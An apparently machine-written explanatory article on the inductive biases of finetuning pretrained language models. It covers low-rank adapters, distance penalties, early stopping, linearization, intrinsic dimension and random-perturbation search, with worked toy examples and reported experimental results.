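# How finetuning a pretrained language model restricts the search for solutions, and what biases the result

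## What finetuning searches over and what narrows the search

Finetuning means further training a neural network that has already learned from a very large body of data. For language models, the first and much longer phase of training is called pretraining. It produces a pretrained model, or base model, which predicts text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) based on the text so far. Almost every assistant in public use is a pretrained model that a developer finetuned to answer questions, follow instructions, refuse some requests or reason step by step.

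Finetuning examples rarely determine a single model, because many different networks would reproduce them equally well and still behave differently on other inputs, which make up most of what a deployed model receives. Which network results depends on where training starts, what it can change and how long it runs. Inductive bias is a training procedure's tendency to reach one solution among the many that fit the data.

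### Training as a search

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. Most of them are in large rectangular tables called weight matrices, which turn one list of numbers into the next as the input passes through the network. The symbol θ denotes all the weights together. In a model with 32 billion weights, θ is a point in a space of 32 billion dimensions, and training is a search through that space.

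A loss function L(θ) guides the search. It is low where the model's predictions match the training data. For text, the usual loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it. Gradient descent computes the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, a list called the gradient ∇L(θ), and moves each weight a little way downhill:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

The learning rate η sets the size of each step. The search is local because each point it visits is a short step from the previous one. Finetuning starts from θ₀, the weights that pretraining produced, rather than from random numbers as pretraining does.

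Supervised finetuning trains the model to imitate given answers. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines it as training on pairs of a prompt and a response with the same next-token loss as pretraining. In reinforcement learning finetuning, the model generates its own answers, a checker scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Between these two stages, many developers add preference training, which uses pairs of a better and a worse answer to the same prompt.

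*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a whole sequence of this kind at the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The reasoning version of the model then went through supervised finetuning, preference training on 200,000 pairs and reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts. For a mathematics problem, a program compared the model's answer with a reference answer and returned 1 or 0. For code it ran test cases, and for open-ended conversation a second language model gave a score between 0 and 1. Each answer's credit was its score minus the average score of all the model's attempts at the same prompt. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the finetuning data of the Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pretraining data. For the 32-billion-parameter model, pretraining and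 its follow-up stages took about 47 days. The first round of finetuning took about nine days, and much of that time went to trying out settings.

Hewitt and Ma point out in *Finetuning*, a set of lecture notes from Columbia University, that large networks can usually reach a loss near zero on a finetuning set even from random weights. Pretraining is therefore not needed to fit the examples, but it affects how the network answers questions outside them. Suppose two networks are trained to answer questions about where universities are, and the training pairs include the University of Pennsylvania and Philadelphia. Asked about Pennsylvania State University, a network that started from random weights might well answer Philadelphia, because the names are similar. One that started from pretrained weights has probably already been trained on text about the university, so it is more likely to answer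 State College. This is a thought experiment, but the same effect occurs in a model small enough to work out by hand.

### Two weights and one data point

Suppose the model y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is trained on one example, x = (1, 1) with y = 2. Any weights that add up to 2 fit it perfectly, so the solutions form a line. The loss ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)² has the same slope with respect to each weight, so gradient descent changes both by the same amount at every step.

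From (0, 0), the model's output is 2 too low, so both weights rise equally until they reach (1, 1). From (3, 0), the output is 1 too high, so both weights fall. At a learning rate of 0.1, the first step leads to (2.9, −0.1) and the second to (2.82, −0.18), and the weights converge to (2.5, −0.5). If we instead hold w₁ at 3 and train only w₂, then w₂ must correct the whole error and ends at −1.

| Start | Trainable weights | End | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (1, 0) |
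|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | both | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| (3, 0) | both | (2.5, −0.5) | 2 | 2.5 |
| (3, 0) | w₂ only | (3, −1) | 2 | 3 |

All three models have zero loss, but for the input (1, 0) they predict 1, 2.5 and 3. These differences come from the starting point and the restriction on w₁, not the data. If (3, 0) stands for the pretrained weights, the base model put a large weight on x₁. Ordinary finetuning kept most of that weight, and the restricted run kept all of it.

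In *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) explain the general rule behind these numbers for linear models with more weights than examples. Every gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so the weights can move from the starting point only along those inputs. Exactly one point they can reach fits the data, and it is the fitting point nearest to the start. If some weights are held fixed, the search also ends at the nearest fitting point among those still allowed.

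A language model's finetuned weights can be written as θ₀ + Δ, where θ₀ is the pretrained weights and Δ is the change made by finetuning. Finetuning searches for a Δ that minimises the loss L(θ₀ + Δ), and anything that limits which Δ it can reach is a search restriction. Four restrictions matter most: the directions in which the weights may change, how far they may move, the number of training steps and examples, and the features already present in the pretrained weights, which make some changes in behaviour much easier to learn than others.

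### Directions

Full finetuning leaves every entry of Δ free. The cheapest way to narrow it is to freeze some layers, which sets their part of Δ to zero, just as the third run above froze w₁. The most popular restriction is subtler. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced at Microsoft, the pretrained matrix W stays frozen and training adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

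W' = W + AB

If W is 4096 × 4096 and the rank is 8, A is 4096 × 8 and B is 8 × 4096, so each has 32,768 entries. The adapter therefore has 65,536 trainable parameters, 256 times fewer than the 16,777,216 in full finetuning of that matrix. Either A or B starts at zero, so AB is zero at first and the search begins exactly at the pretrained model.

With rank 1, A is a single column u and B is a single row v. For an input x, the adapter adds u·(v·x) to the output, which means it measures how far x points along v and adds that much of u. A rank-8 adapter can do this along eight independent directions, which are learned during training. A more restrictive experiment fixes random directions before training and counts how many a task needs. This number is called the task's intrinsic dimension.

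The rank limit excludes much of what full finetuning changes. In a full finetuning run on a model with half a billion parameters, Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, found that the strongest direction of a matrix's update held on average 4.2% of its energy (the sum of its squared entries), against 0.6% for a random matrix. Capturing 90% of the energy took more than half of the directions. A full update therefore has a few strong directions and a very long tail, so a rank-8 adapter cannot copy it. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) similarly reports that for models finetuned to follow multi-step procedures, even an ideal rank-128 adapter would capture less than half of the full update in each matrix.

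An adapter may fit the data without copying the full update. A concentrated update is also no sign of useful learning, since Altaf got the most concentrated one by training on text with its words shuffled. Behaviour is the better test. In the procedure experiments, full finetuning beat LoRA in all three domains and at every rank. The rank-32 adapter did worse than full finetuning even though its overall loss was lower, so what happened in the two-weight example also happens in a model people might use.

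### Distance

A developer can also leave all directions open and charge for distance. The usual form adds a penalty to the loss:

minimise L(θ₀ + Δ) + (λ/2)‖Δ‖²

Since Δ = θ − θ₀, the added term is (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖², which penalizes the squared distance from the pretrained weights. The term is zero when λ = 0, and as λ grows, the weights that minimize the total loss move back towards θ₀. In the two-weight model started at (3, 0), each weight falls by 1/(λ + 2). At λ = 1 the search stops at about (2.67, −0.33), where the model predicts 2.33 for the training example. Some error remains because the penalty keeps the weights close to their starting values.

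*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) measured that trade-off with a slightly modified penalty on RoBERTa-base, an older language model with 125 million parameters, trained with LoRA. When the model was trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative, the weights moved a distance of 2.52 without a penalty and 0.34 at λ = 10, while accuracy went from 91.6% to 91.2%. At λ = 50 the distance fell to 0.29 and accuracy to 89.3%. On a second task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, accuracy stayed at about 80% up to λ = 10 and fell to 74.6% at λ = 50. Good solutions evidently lay much closer to the pretrained weights than those found without a penalty, though these are small classification tasks and harder ones may require moving further from the pretrained weights.

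Hewitt and Ma say that practitioners seldom use this penalty, partly because it penalizes changes to every weight at the same rate, when some weights may need to move a lot. A more common penalty measures distance in the model's outputs. The KL divergence from the pretrained distribution p₀ to the finetuned distribution p is the sum, over all possible next tokens, of p₀ · log(p₀/p). It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows when finetuning takes probability away from tokens that the pretrained model favoured. The right strength for this penalty also depends on the task. For example, a model that learned mostly English has to change its outputs drastically to translate into Tamil, even though its English training helps. Ettinger and colleagues dropped the KL term from their reinforcement learning to allow freer updates, and reported no resulting instability.

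Even without an explicit penalty, the weights often stay close to their pretrained values. Altaf compared released instruction-following models with their base models and found that their weights had a cosine similarity of 0.99 or more, where 1 means they point in the same direction. For specialist mathematics and code models, which their developers had trained on far more data, the similarity was 0.20 to 0.60. Both kinds are pretrained models that were trained further, so the label "finetuned" is a poor guide to how much a model's weights have changed.

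*Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan, 2026), from the company Abacus.AI, reports the shortest distance recorded here. Finetuning a 120-billion-parameter model changed the adapted matrices by about 3 parts in 100,000, relative to the size of the weights. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of long coding tasks, rose from 60.7 to 69.1. Versions from the same run that had moved further from the base model solved fewer tasks.

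Changes this small are hard to count. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that 68.5% to 96.0% of the parameters stayed exactly the same after reinforcement learning, although all of them were free to change. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that about 98% of the parameters changed in versions of a 14-billion-parameter model, including under reinforcement learning. Part of the disagreement is probably due to rounding. Models often store weights in a 16-bit format in which, as Sandha and colleagues calculate, a change smaller than about 0.2% to 0.4% of a weight's size is lost to rounding. Altaf's first runs used that format, and 77% to 98% of the weights never moved for that reason alone. The threshold for counting a change also matters. *What Broke & Why* (2026) counted a weight as changed only if it moved by more than one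 percent of the typical spread of the weights in its matrix, and found no changed weights in either a full finetuning run or a LoRA run. Under all these ways of counting, reinforcement learning moves individual weights very little.

A small change to the weights can still have a large effect. When Altaf replaced a finetuning update with a random one of the same size, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems could fall from 60% to 5%. A distance limit restricts how far the search may go from θ₀, but the models within that distance include broken ones as well as improved ones.

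### Steps and examples

Stopping training early also limits the distance from θ₀. After two steps from (3, 0), the two-weight search reaches (2.82, −0.18), the same point where it would settle under a distance penalty with λ of about 3.6. With a small enough learning rate, early stopping and a distance penalty have much the same effect. For models with a squared-error loss, Rahimi Afzal and colleagues proved upper bounds on the distance from θ₀ that grow in proportion to training time without a penalty and level off with one.

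Training budgets differ greatly between phases. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports a controlled series of runs in which a one-billion-parameter model had 95,368 steps of pretraining on 200 billion tokens and 1,679 steps of supervised finetuning on 859,490 examples. The peak learning rate was 40 times lower in finetuning. Adam, the usual optimiser, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so the number of steps times the peak learning rate gives a crude ceiling on how far a weight can drift. This ceiling was about 2,000 times lower for supervised finetuning than for pretraining. Reinforcement learning then ran for up to 3,000 steps, each on 128 prompts with eight answers per prompt.

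More examples narrow the set of solutions that fit, but they also let training move the weights in more directions. If we add the example x = (1, 0), y = 3 to the two-weight problem, only (3, −1) fits both examples, so the starting point no longer affects which solution training finds. The second example also lets training move the weights in a new direction, since the first could push them only along the diagonal. A language model has so many weights that a finetuning set seldom comes near to determining all of them, so the other restrictions settle what the examples leave open.

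Reinforcement learning has a limit that supervised finetuning lacks, because the model generates part of its own training data. Under Olmo 3's scoring rule, an answer earns credit only if its score differs from the average for its prompt. If every attempt at a problem fails, every credit is zero and the problem doesn't change the weights. Ettinger and colleagues removed such groups of attempts from training. The model therefore can't learn from a prompt until it produces at least one answer that scores better than the rest.

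### What the pretrained features make cheap

The last restriction is in the pretrained weights themselves. No one imposes it, and it still operates when every weight is trainable and no penalty applies. For a small change Δ, the output f of the network on an input is approximately

f(θ₀ + Δ) ≈ f(θ₀) + ∇f(θ₀)·Δ

This is the first-order approximation. The gradient ∇f(θ₀) is a list with one entry per weight, which gives the change in the output for a small change in that weight. Each input has its own list, computed from the pretrained network. As long as the approximation holds, finetuning amounts to fitting a linear model that uses these lists as its features, in place of the (x₁, x₂) above. Pretraining determines the features, and finetuning only adjusts their coefficients. Researchers call this the lazy regime, and they call it the rich regime when training also changes the features.

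The formula also shows that a gradient descent step on one input changes the output on another in proportion to the inner product of their two lists. In the two-weight model, the inner product of (1, 1) with itself is 2, and with (1, 0) it is 1, so training on (1, 1) changes the output for (1, 0) half as much as the output for (1, 1). When training started from weights (3, 0), the output for (1, 1) fell by 1 and the output for (1, 0) fell by 0.5, from 3 to 2.5. In a language model, these inner products exist before finetuning begins, so pretraining has largely determined which other questions a finetuning example will affect.

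Pretraining affects how far the weights must move to produce a given change in behaviour. Suppose it delivers the first feature at three times its former strength, so the model is y = w₁·3x₁ + w₂x₂. Starting again at (0, 0) with the same single example, gradient descent ends at (0.6, 0.2). The model now predicts 1.8 for (1, 0) and 0.2 for (0, 1), where the original model predicted 1 for both. The data support the two features equally, but the stronger one accounts for nine tenths of the prediction on the training example because it reduces the error with less movement of the weights. Much of what a base model has stored in this way is implicit knowledge, meaning features and abilities that it may never show unprompted but that a short finetuning run can bring out.

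The optimiser also affects the result. Early in training, Adam's updates depend mostly on the sign of each slope, not its size. In the example just given, a rule based on signs alone would move both weights equally and end at (0.5, 0.5), giving a prediction of 1.5 for (1, 0).

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested how well the first-order approximation describes real finetuning, using RoBERTa-base on 14 language tasks with 16 or 64 training examples per category. A linear fit on the pretrained gradients came close to real finetuning on 12 of the tasks, and on 8 the course of training consistently followed the approximation. The criterion was fairly lenient, since the approximate model had to recover only half or more of the improvement that finetuning brought.

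The approximation worked best when the prompt made the task resemble pretraining, for instance by having the model fill in "great" or "terrible" after a film review. It did much worse on a task that involved sorting questions by type, where the prompt was only a colon. With 16 examples per category, finetuning reached 80.3% accuracy on that task, while the fit on fixed features reached only 56.0%. Malladi and colleagues suggest that a poorly chosen prompt forces the model to adapt more, and this result is consistent with that. The approximation breaks down when the pretrained features don't suit the task, because finetuning then has to build new ones instead of reusing them.

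The rule about the nearest solution has similar limits. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (2020) proves that, for the first-order version of a network, gradient descent with a small enough learning rate ends at the weights closest to θ₀ among the weights that fit the data. It leaves open whether the full network does the same. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) studied networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive signals on and block negative ones, and found that their solutions depend on a selection among the data that has no counterpart in linear models. For a light finetuning run on a task that resembles pretraining, "the nearest model that fits" is a reasonable first guess at the result, but it gets worse the longer the training runs and the more the features have to change.

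## Finetuning along random directions and by random guessing

If good models are plentiful near θ₀, even a severely restricted search should find one. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) trained only a few hundred numbers, each of which moved the whole model in a random direction. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) replaced training with random guessing: they added random noise to the weights thousands of times and kept the copies that scored best. Both searches succeeded, but the two experiments measure different things, and later replications have changed how the success of random guessing is interpreted.

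### Training along random directions

The two-weight model shows why random directions can work. It starts at (3, 0), and any weights that add up to 2 fit its single example. Suppose training may move the weights only along the direction (2, 1). The weights are then (3 + 2z, z), where z is the only trainable number, and z = −1/3 fits the example exactly, at (2.33, −0.33). The direction (1, 3) leads to (2.75, −0.75). The solutions form a line, so every direction works except (1, −1), which is parallel to that line. One trainable number is enough, so the problem has an intrinsic dimension of 1. But the direction affects which solution training finds. For the input (1, 0), the first model predicts 2.33 and the second predicts 2.75.

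Aghajanyan and colleagues did the same with language models that have hundreds of millions of weights:

θ = θ₀ + Pz

Here z is a list of d trainable numbers, and P is a table of random numbers with one row per weight and d columns. They draw P once and keep it fixed. They start z at zero, so the search begins at the pretrained model. At each step they compute the gradient of the loss with respect to all the weights, multiply it by the transpose of P to get the gradient for z, and update z. Changing one entry of z shifts all the weights in proportions set by P before training, whereas a low-rank adapter learns its directions during training.

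For RoBERTa-Large, which has 355 million weights, storing P with 1,000 columns would take 1.42 terabytes. The group therefore used the Fastfood transform, which computes Pz from a few structured random matrices without writing out P. In a refined version, they also trained one scaling number per layer, counted as part of d, so that training could concentrate the change in the layers that mattered most for the task.

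They defined the intrinsic dimension of a task as the smallest d that reaches 90% of the score of full finetuning. If full finetuning gets 85% of the answers right, the target is 76.5%. This standard is fairly lenient. On a yes-or-no task with balanced answers, a coin flip scores 50%, so 76.5% is only about three quarters of the way from chance to the full result. However, the measured number is an upper limit, since better-chosen directions might reach the target with fewer.

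The main tests used two tasks. In MRPC, the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing, with about 3,700 training examples. QQP asks the same about pairs of questions and has about 363,000. For each model and task, the group ran 100 trainings with d between 10 and 10,000. With the layer scaling included, the smallest d that met the standard was:

| Model | MRPC | QQP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
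| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

Training about 200 numbers, which take up less than a kilobyte, was therefore enough to bring RoBERTa-Large to 90% of its full performance on MRPC. QQP has almost a hundred times as many examples as MRPC, but RoBERTa-Large needed less than four times as many trainable numbers for it. Without the layer scaling, MRPC required 322. Later work on mathematical reasoning needed only 13 trainable numbers.

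To find out why so few dimensions are enough, Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a new RoBERTa-Base from scratch for 200,000 steps and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 steps. The intrinsic dimension fell steadily, even though pretraining didn't use data from those tasks. At every stage, judging the sentiment of Yelp reviews took fewer dimensions than ANLI, a deliberately difficult test of logical inference. This fits the earlier point about features, that finetuning has less to specify when pretraining has already covered more of the task.

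Larger models also tended to need fewer dimensions. The evidence is weaker here, because the group compared published models that differed in training data and method as well as size. A controlled comparison would have required pretraining many models, and the group lacked the resources to do that. Among models with around 100 million weights, those pretrained with RoBERTa's method needed the fewest dimensions, so size isn't the only factor.

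They then used the intrinsic dimension to explain why finetuning on a few thousand examples doesn't simply memorise them. For a model trained in a random subspace with d trainable numbers and m examples, they derived a bound that holds with high probability:

test error ≤ training error + O(√(d/m))

The reasoning is about compression, since anyone who has θ₀ and the random seed for P can rebuild the finetuned model from d numbers. If each number has a fixed precision, only so many different models are possible, and the fewer there are, the less likely one of them is to fit m examples by luck. For RoBERTa-Large on MRPC, √(207/3,700) is about 0.24. Replacing d with all 355 million weights gives about 310, which is useless as a limit because an error rate can't exceed 1.

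The O notation omits an unknown constant, so the error could exceed 0.24. The bound also covers only models trained in such a subspace, and Aghajanyan and colleagues acknowledge that no one had shown that ordinary finetuning stays in one. Like most bounds of this type, it applies only to new examples drawn from the same source as the training data.

### Guessing instead of training

Random guessing has to hit a good model directly, without a gradient to lead it there. If a share p of the neighbours are good, the probability that N independent guesses include at least one of them is

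1 − (1 − p)^N

If 1% of neighbours are good, 300 guesses will include at least one good neighbour 95% of the time. If one in a million is good, 300 guesses will include one only 0.03% of the time, and reaching 95% takes about 3 million guesses. Checking each of those on 200 problems would require generating 600 million answers. So guessing is practical only if good neighbours are fairly common, and whether it succeeds gives a rough estimate of p, the fraction of neighbours that are good.

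Gan and Isola call this share the solution density. They define it as the probability that a model's score s rises by at least a margin m when every weight receives independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ:

δ(m) = P[ s(θ₀ + ε) ≥ s(θ₀) + m ]

RandOpt is a method based on this idea. It makes 5,000 copies of a model, adds noise to each with σ at 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003, scores them on 200 training problems and keeps the best 50. For a new problem, each of the 50 copies writes an answer, and RandOpt returns the most common one. The copies can be scored in parallel, so with enough computers the search takes only as long as scoring one copy. On a cluster of 200 processors, a run with 2,000 copies took 3.2 minutes.

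The experiments covered six models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights and seven tasks. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers into a sum that hits a target. GSM8K has school word problems, while MATH-500 and OlympiadBench have competition mathematics. The other tasks were writing short Python programs (MBPP), putting the sentences of a story in order (ROCStories) and classifying chemical reactions (USPTO). The comparison methods had about the same training computation. PPO and GRPO are standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Evolution strategies (ES) also perturb the weights at random, but they average the perturbations according to their scores, take a step in that direction and repeat. A selection of the accuracies, in percent:

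| Model and task | Before | PPO | GRPO | ES | RandOpt, 50 votes | ES, 50 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct, Countdown | 0.1 | 14.8 | 13.0 | 14.9 | 8.4 | 11.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, GSM8K | 79.8 | 83.1 | 83.2 | 85.8 | 87.1 | 87.9 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, Countdown | 64.8 | 69.0 | 68.5 | 71.0 | 85.0 | 75.6 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, USPTO | 27.2 | 40.2 | 51.0 | 45.2 | 43.0 | 46.3 |
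| Olmo 3 7B base, MBPP | 29.1 | 57.9 | 58.5 | 61.8 | 40.5 | 56.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Countdown | 10.8 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 60.3 | 63.6 | 62.5 |

RandOpt beat the single-answer versions of PPO, GRPO and ES in 26 of the 42 combinations of model and task. That is remarkable for a method with no learning rule, but RandOpt took a vote over 50 answers, while the other methods gave only one. Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026) point out how much the vote contributes in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* On GSM8K with the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, RandOpt scored 76.4% with 50 voters and 67.9% with only the best copy. PPO and GRPO scored about 72% with one answer each. The vote also takes 50 times as much compute per answer. Gan and Isola largely removed this extra compute by finetuning a single model on the voters' answers, which reached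 74.9%. MIT's *Iterative RandOpt* describes a follow-up that restarts the guessing from the resulting model.

Density rose sharply with model size. In the Qwen2.5 family, none of the noisy copies of the 0.5-billion-weight model matched or beat the original on GSM8K, while 64% of the copies of the 32-billion-weight model did. On Countdown, the share rose from 8% to 60%. But these figures count ties as successes. If noise merely shuffled which problems a model got right, about half the copies would match or beat the original, so much of the increase may mean only that large models are more robust to noise. The trend also held for gains of at least five points, which robustness alone would not explain. Gan and Isola also found that copies that did well on one task often did badly on others, and more so in larger models.

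Pretraining seems essential. Guessing around untrained weights scored near zero at every model size, and guessing didn't help a GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion weights. In a small experiment on predicting curves, randomly changing the weights of a network trained on many kinds of curve sometimes produced one that continued a straight line well, but this never happened with an untrained network. A network trained only on straight lines already predicted them almost perfectly, and changing its weights brought no improvement.

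Most of this evidence comes from models that had already been finetuned to follow instructions, rather than only pretrained. These include five of the six language models and the models used to measure density. On Olmo 3 7B, the only base model of the six, RandOpt improved on the starting score in all seven tasks but beat all three of PPO, GRPO and ES only on Countdown.

About 60% of the 3-billion-weight Qwen model's gain on GSM8K came from formatting. Gan and Isola found that on 19.0% of the problems, the original model gave the right number but in a form that the automatic checker rejected. On another 12.3%, its answer was wrong and the vote corrected it. Formatting also accounted for a large part of GRPO's gain, so the effect isn't specific to guessing.

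### What the replications found

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reran the released code. For Olmo 3 7B Instruct, accuracy rose by 25.2 points on Countdown and 19.0 on MATH-500, larger gains than in the original experiments. For the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, RandOpt reached only 33.2% on Countdown, whereas Gan and Isola had reported 52.7%.

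They then asked whether the weights had to change at all. In their alternative, the network stays frozen, and each copy instead gets its own list of random numbers, one for every token in the vocabulary. The copy adds these numbers to its token scores at every step of every answer. If a token's random number is ε, its probability is multiplied by exp(σε) before rescaling, so one copy may consistently prefer "so" and another "thus". At σ = 2, the setting for Olmo in one set of experiments, a token with ε = 1 becomes about 7.4 times as likely relative to a token with ε = 0. Selection and voting work as before. A further comparison used neither noise nor selection, only a vote over 50 ordinary random samples from the unmodified model. With the original code and the same number of guesses, the accuracies were:

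| Model and task | Before | Noise in weights | Noise in token scores | Vote only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, Countdown | 66.6 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 92.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, MATH-500 | 51.0 | 70.0 | 72.7 | 67.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, USPTO | 28.6 | 42.6 | 39.8 | 36.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct, Countdown | 12.5 | 33.2 | 40.4 | 24.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct, USPTO | 6.3 | 31.9 | 31.9 | 2.5 |

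The two kinds of noise were statistically indistinguishable on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each did better on three of the other six. On Countdown with Olmo, plain voting did as well as either kind of noise. Gan and Isola had reported 66.8% for plain voting in that case, so their baseline was far too weak, possibly because of the sampling settings. Selection still helped the weaker Qwen model, whose ordinary samples were wrong too often for voting to correct.

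The last row of the table shows how misleading a gain can be. Random search raised the Qwen model's accuracy on the chemistry task from 6.3% to 31.9% by finding copies that always name the most common type of reaction, which gives an accuracy of exactly 31.9%. These copies count as experts under the definition of solution density, even though their higher accuracy reflects no added knowledge of chemistry.

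Dufour and colleagues also looked at individual copies of Olmo on Countdown. The best one gained 11 points on the problems used for selection but only 2.4 points on new ones. The top copies averaged 69.7% on new problems, against 69.4% for copies chosen at random and 67.7% for the original. Luck can produce a gap as large as the one between the best copy's two gains. If every copy had a true accuracy of 67% and each problem were an independent draw, scores on 200 problems would have a standard deviation of 3.3 points, and the highest of 5,000 scores would typically be about 12 points too high. The real effect is somewhat smaller, since some problems are so easy that every copy solves them, but a top score is clearly weak evidence that a copy is good.

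Voting works even when no copy is excellent, because wrong answers tend to differ from each other while right ones agree. If each voter is right 40% of the time and the wrong answers are all different, the right answer wins easily. The noise only has to make the copies err in different ways. Much of RandOpt's success therefore isn't evidence that the weights near a pretrained model contain many better models. This doesn't refute the idea either. Dufour and colleagues tested language models only up to 7 billion weights, smaller than the models in which Gan and Isola measured the highest densities.

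They also tested how well the first-order approximation describes the guesses. At σ = 0.001, a linear calculation from the original weights correctly predicted 89.7% of the cases in which noise changed the model's preferred next token, but at σ = 0.006 it predicted only 25.3%. RandOpt's smallest perturbations thus mostly reweight features that the model already has. The density measurements used σ = 0.005, where the approximation largely fails.

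In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) counted good neighbours more strictly. For each of 18 models and several noise sizes, they drew 300 noisy copies, kept the 20 best on a set of 32 problems and tested those again on 64 new ones. They counted a copy as an expert only if it gained at least ten points on the new problems and still wrote fluently. On GSM8K they found experts in 12 of the 18 models, and on average a fifth of the 20 finalists qualified. That is 4 in 300, or 1.3%, plus any that the first round missed. By the formula above, a few hundred guesses are enough to succeed at this density. However, a gain of ten points on 64 problems is only seven extra correct answers, so some of these experts were probably lucky too.

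Gröger and colleagues also suggest why density varies. For nine behaviours, such as answering in French or copying the input, they first trained a fixed shift to the model's internal signals that produced the behaviour. They then measured how far they could rescale and rotate the shift before it lost half its effect. Where only small distortions were tolerable, guessing found no experts. In the quarter of cases with the widest tolerance, it found at least one expert 17% of the time. Guessing therefore has its own inductive bias. It is most likely to hit the solution that takes up the most room, whereas gradient descent in the two-weight model ends at the nearest solution. Solutions such as fixing the answer format or always naming the same reaction probably take up a lot of room, because many different changes to the weights would produce them.

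### Why few dimensions don't imply many solutions

In the two-weight model, training one number along almost any direction finds a perfect solution. Suppose we guess randomly instead, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each weight and accepting any model whose output for (1, 1) is within 0.01 of 2. That output is the sum of the weights, which has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of √2, so each guess has about a 0.44% chance of success. It takes about 680 guesses to have a 95% chance of at least one success.

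The gap widens quickly as the task gets more demanding. Ten separate copies of the problem have 20 weights in all and ten outputs to get right. The intrinsic dimension rises from 1 to 10, because ten random directions are enough to satisfy ten linear conditions. The probability that a guess satisfies all ten falls to 0.0044¹⁰, or about 3 in 10²⁴. Each new condition adds one to the dimension but multiplies the probability of guessing a solution by a small fraction. A task with an intrinsic dimension of 207, like MRPC for RoBERTa-Large, could therefore be easy to learn along random directions but practically impossible to solve by guessing.

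Density also depends heavily on what counts as a good guess. If any output within 0.5 of 2 is acceptable, the chance of a good guess in the original problem rises from 0.44% to 22%, while the intrinsic dimension stays at 1. This matters when comparing the experiments, because Aghajanyan and colleagues required 90% of the full finetuning score, while Gan and Isola counted any copy that beat its starting point by a chosen margin. Having more weights need not lower the density, since adding a billion weights that don't affect the output would leave the chance of a good guess unchanged. Gan and Isola suggest that something similar helps explain their results: most directions do little harm, and a few that matter for the task are spread through the whole space.

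A high density of good neighbours implies a fairly low intrinsic dimension, though we can infer almost nothing about density from a low intrinsic dimension. If 1% of neighbours are good, 300 random perturbations include a good one 95% of the time, and a subspace built from those perturbations contains all of them. About 300 random dimensions are therefore usually enough to reach the same standard.

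Cendra and colleagues combined the two approaches by searching for a single good model in a random 64-dimensional subspace around Qwen2.5 models. One version picked 200 candidates at random. The other used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next candidate. On Countdown, random picks in the subspace raised the 3-billion-weight model's accuracy from 15.5% to 15.8%, the guided search raised it to 19.7%, and RandOpt, with 1,000 guesses across all the weights, raised it to 18.9%. One of the ten guided runs found a model that scored 34.5%, but later runs in the same subspace failed to find it again, so models this good were rare enough that even a guided search usually missed them.

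A better search also finds more models that score well on the selection problems but not on new ones. On MATH-500 the guided search achieved the highest selection scores for both model sizes, but its chosen models did worse than the originals on new problems. In one GSM8K run with the 1.5-billion-weight model, the selection score rose from about 80% to 88% among the top candidates while accuracy on new problems stayed near 68%. Using 1,000 selection problems instead of 200 raised the best result of nine runs from 71.0% to 73.5%, so part of the difficulty was recognising good models rather than reaching them.

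Lžičař's *Auditing Neural Thickets with Low-Rank Routes* reports the same difficulty with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It compared searching small subspaces, all within the span of eight perturbations, with selecting among perturbations of the full model, with the same total number of queries for each. On four Countdown test windows, searching the small subspaces did better on two and worse on two when the model was chosen before the test. Choosing the model using the test answers gave better results, but those answers aren't available in deployment. Lžičař concludes that experts may be dense around pretrained weights without being easy to find.

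## Teaching mathematical reasoning with thirteen trained numbers

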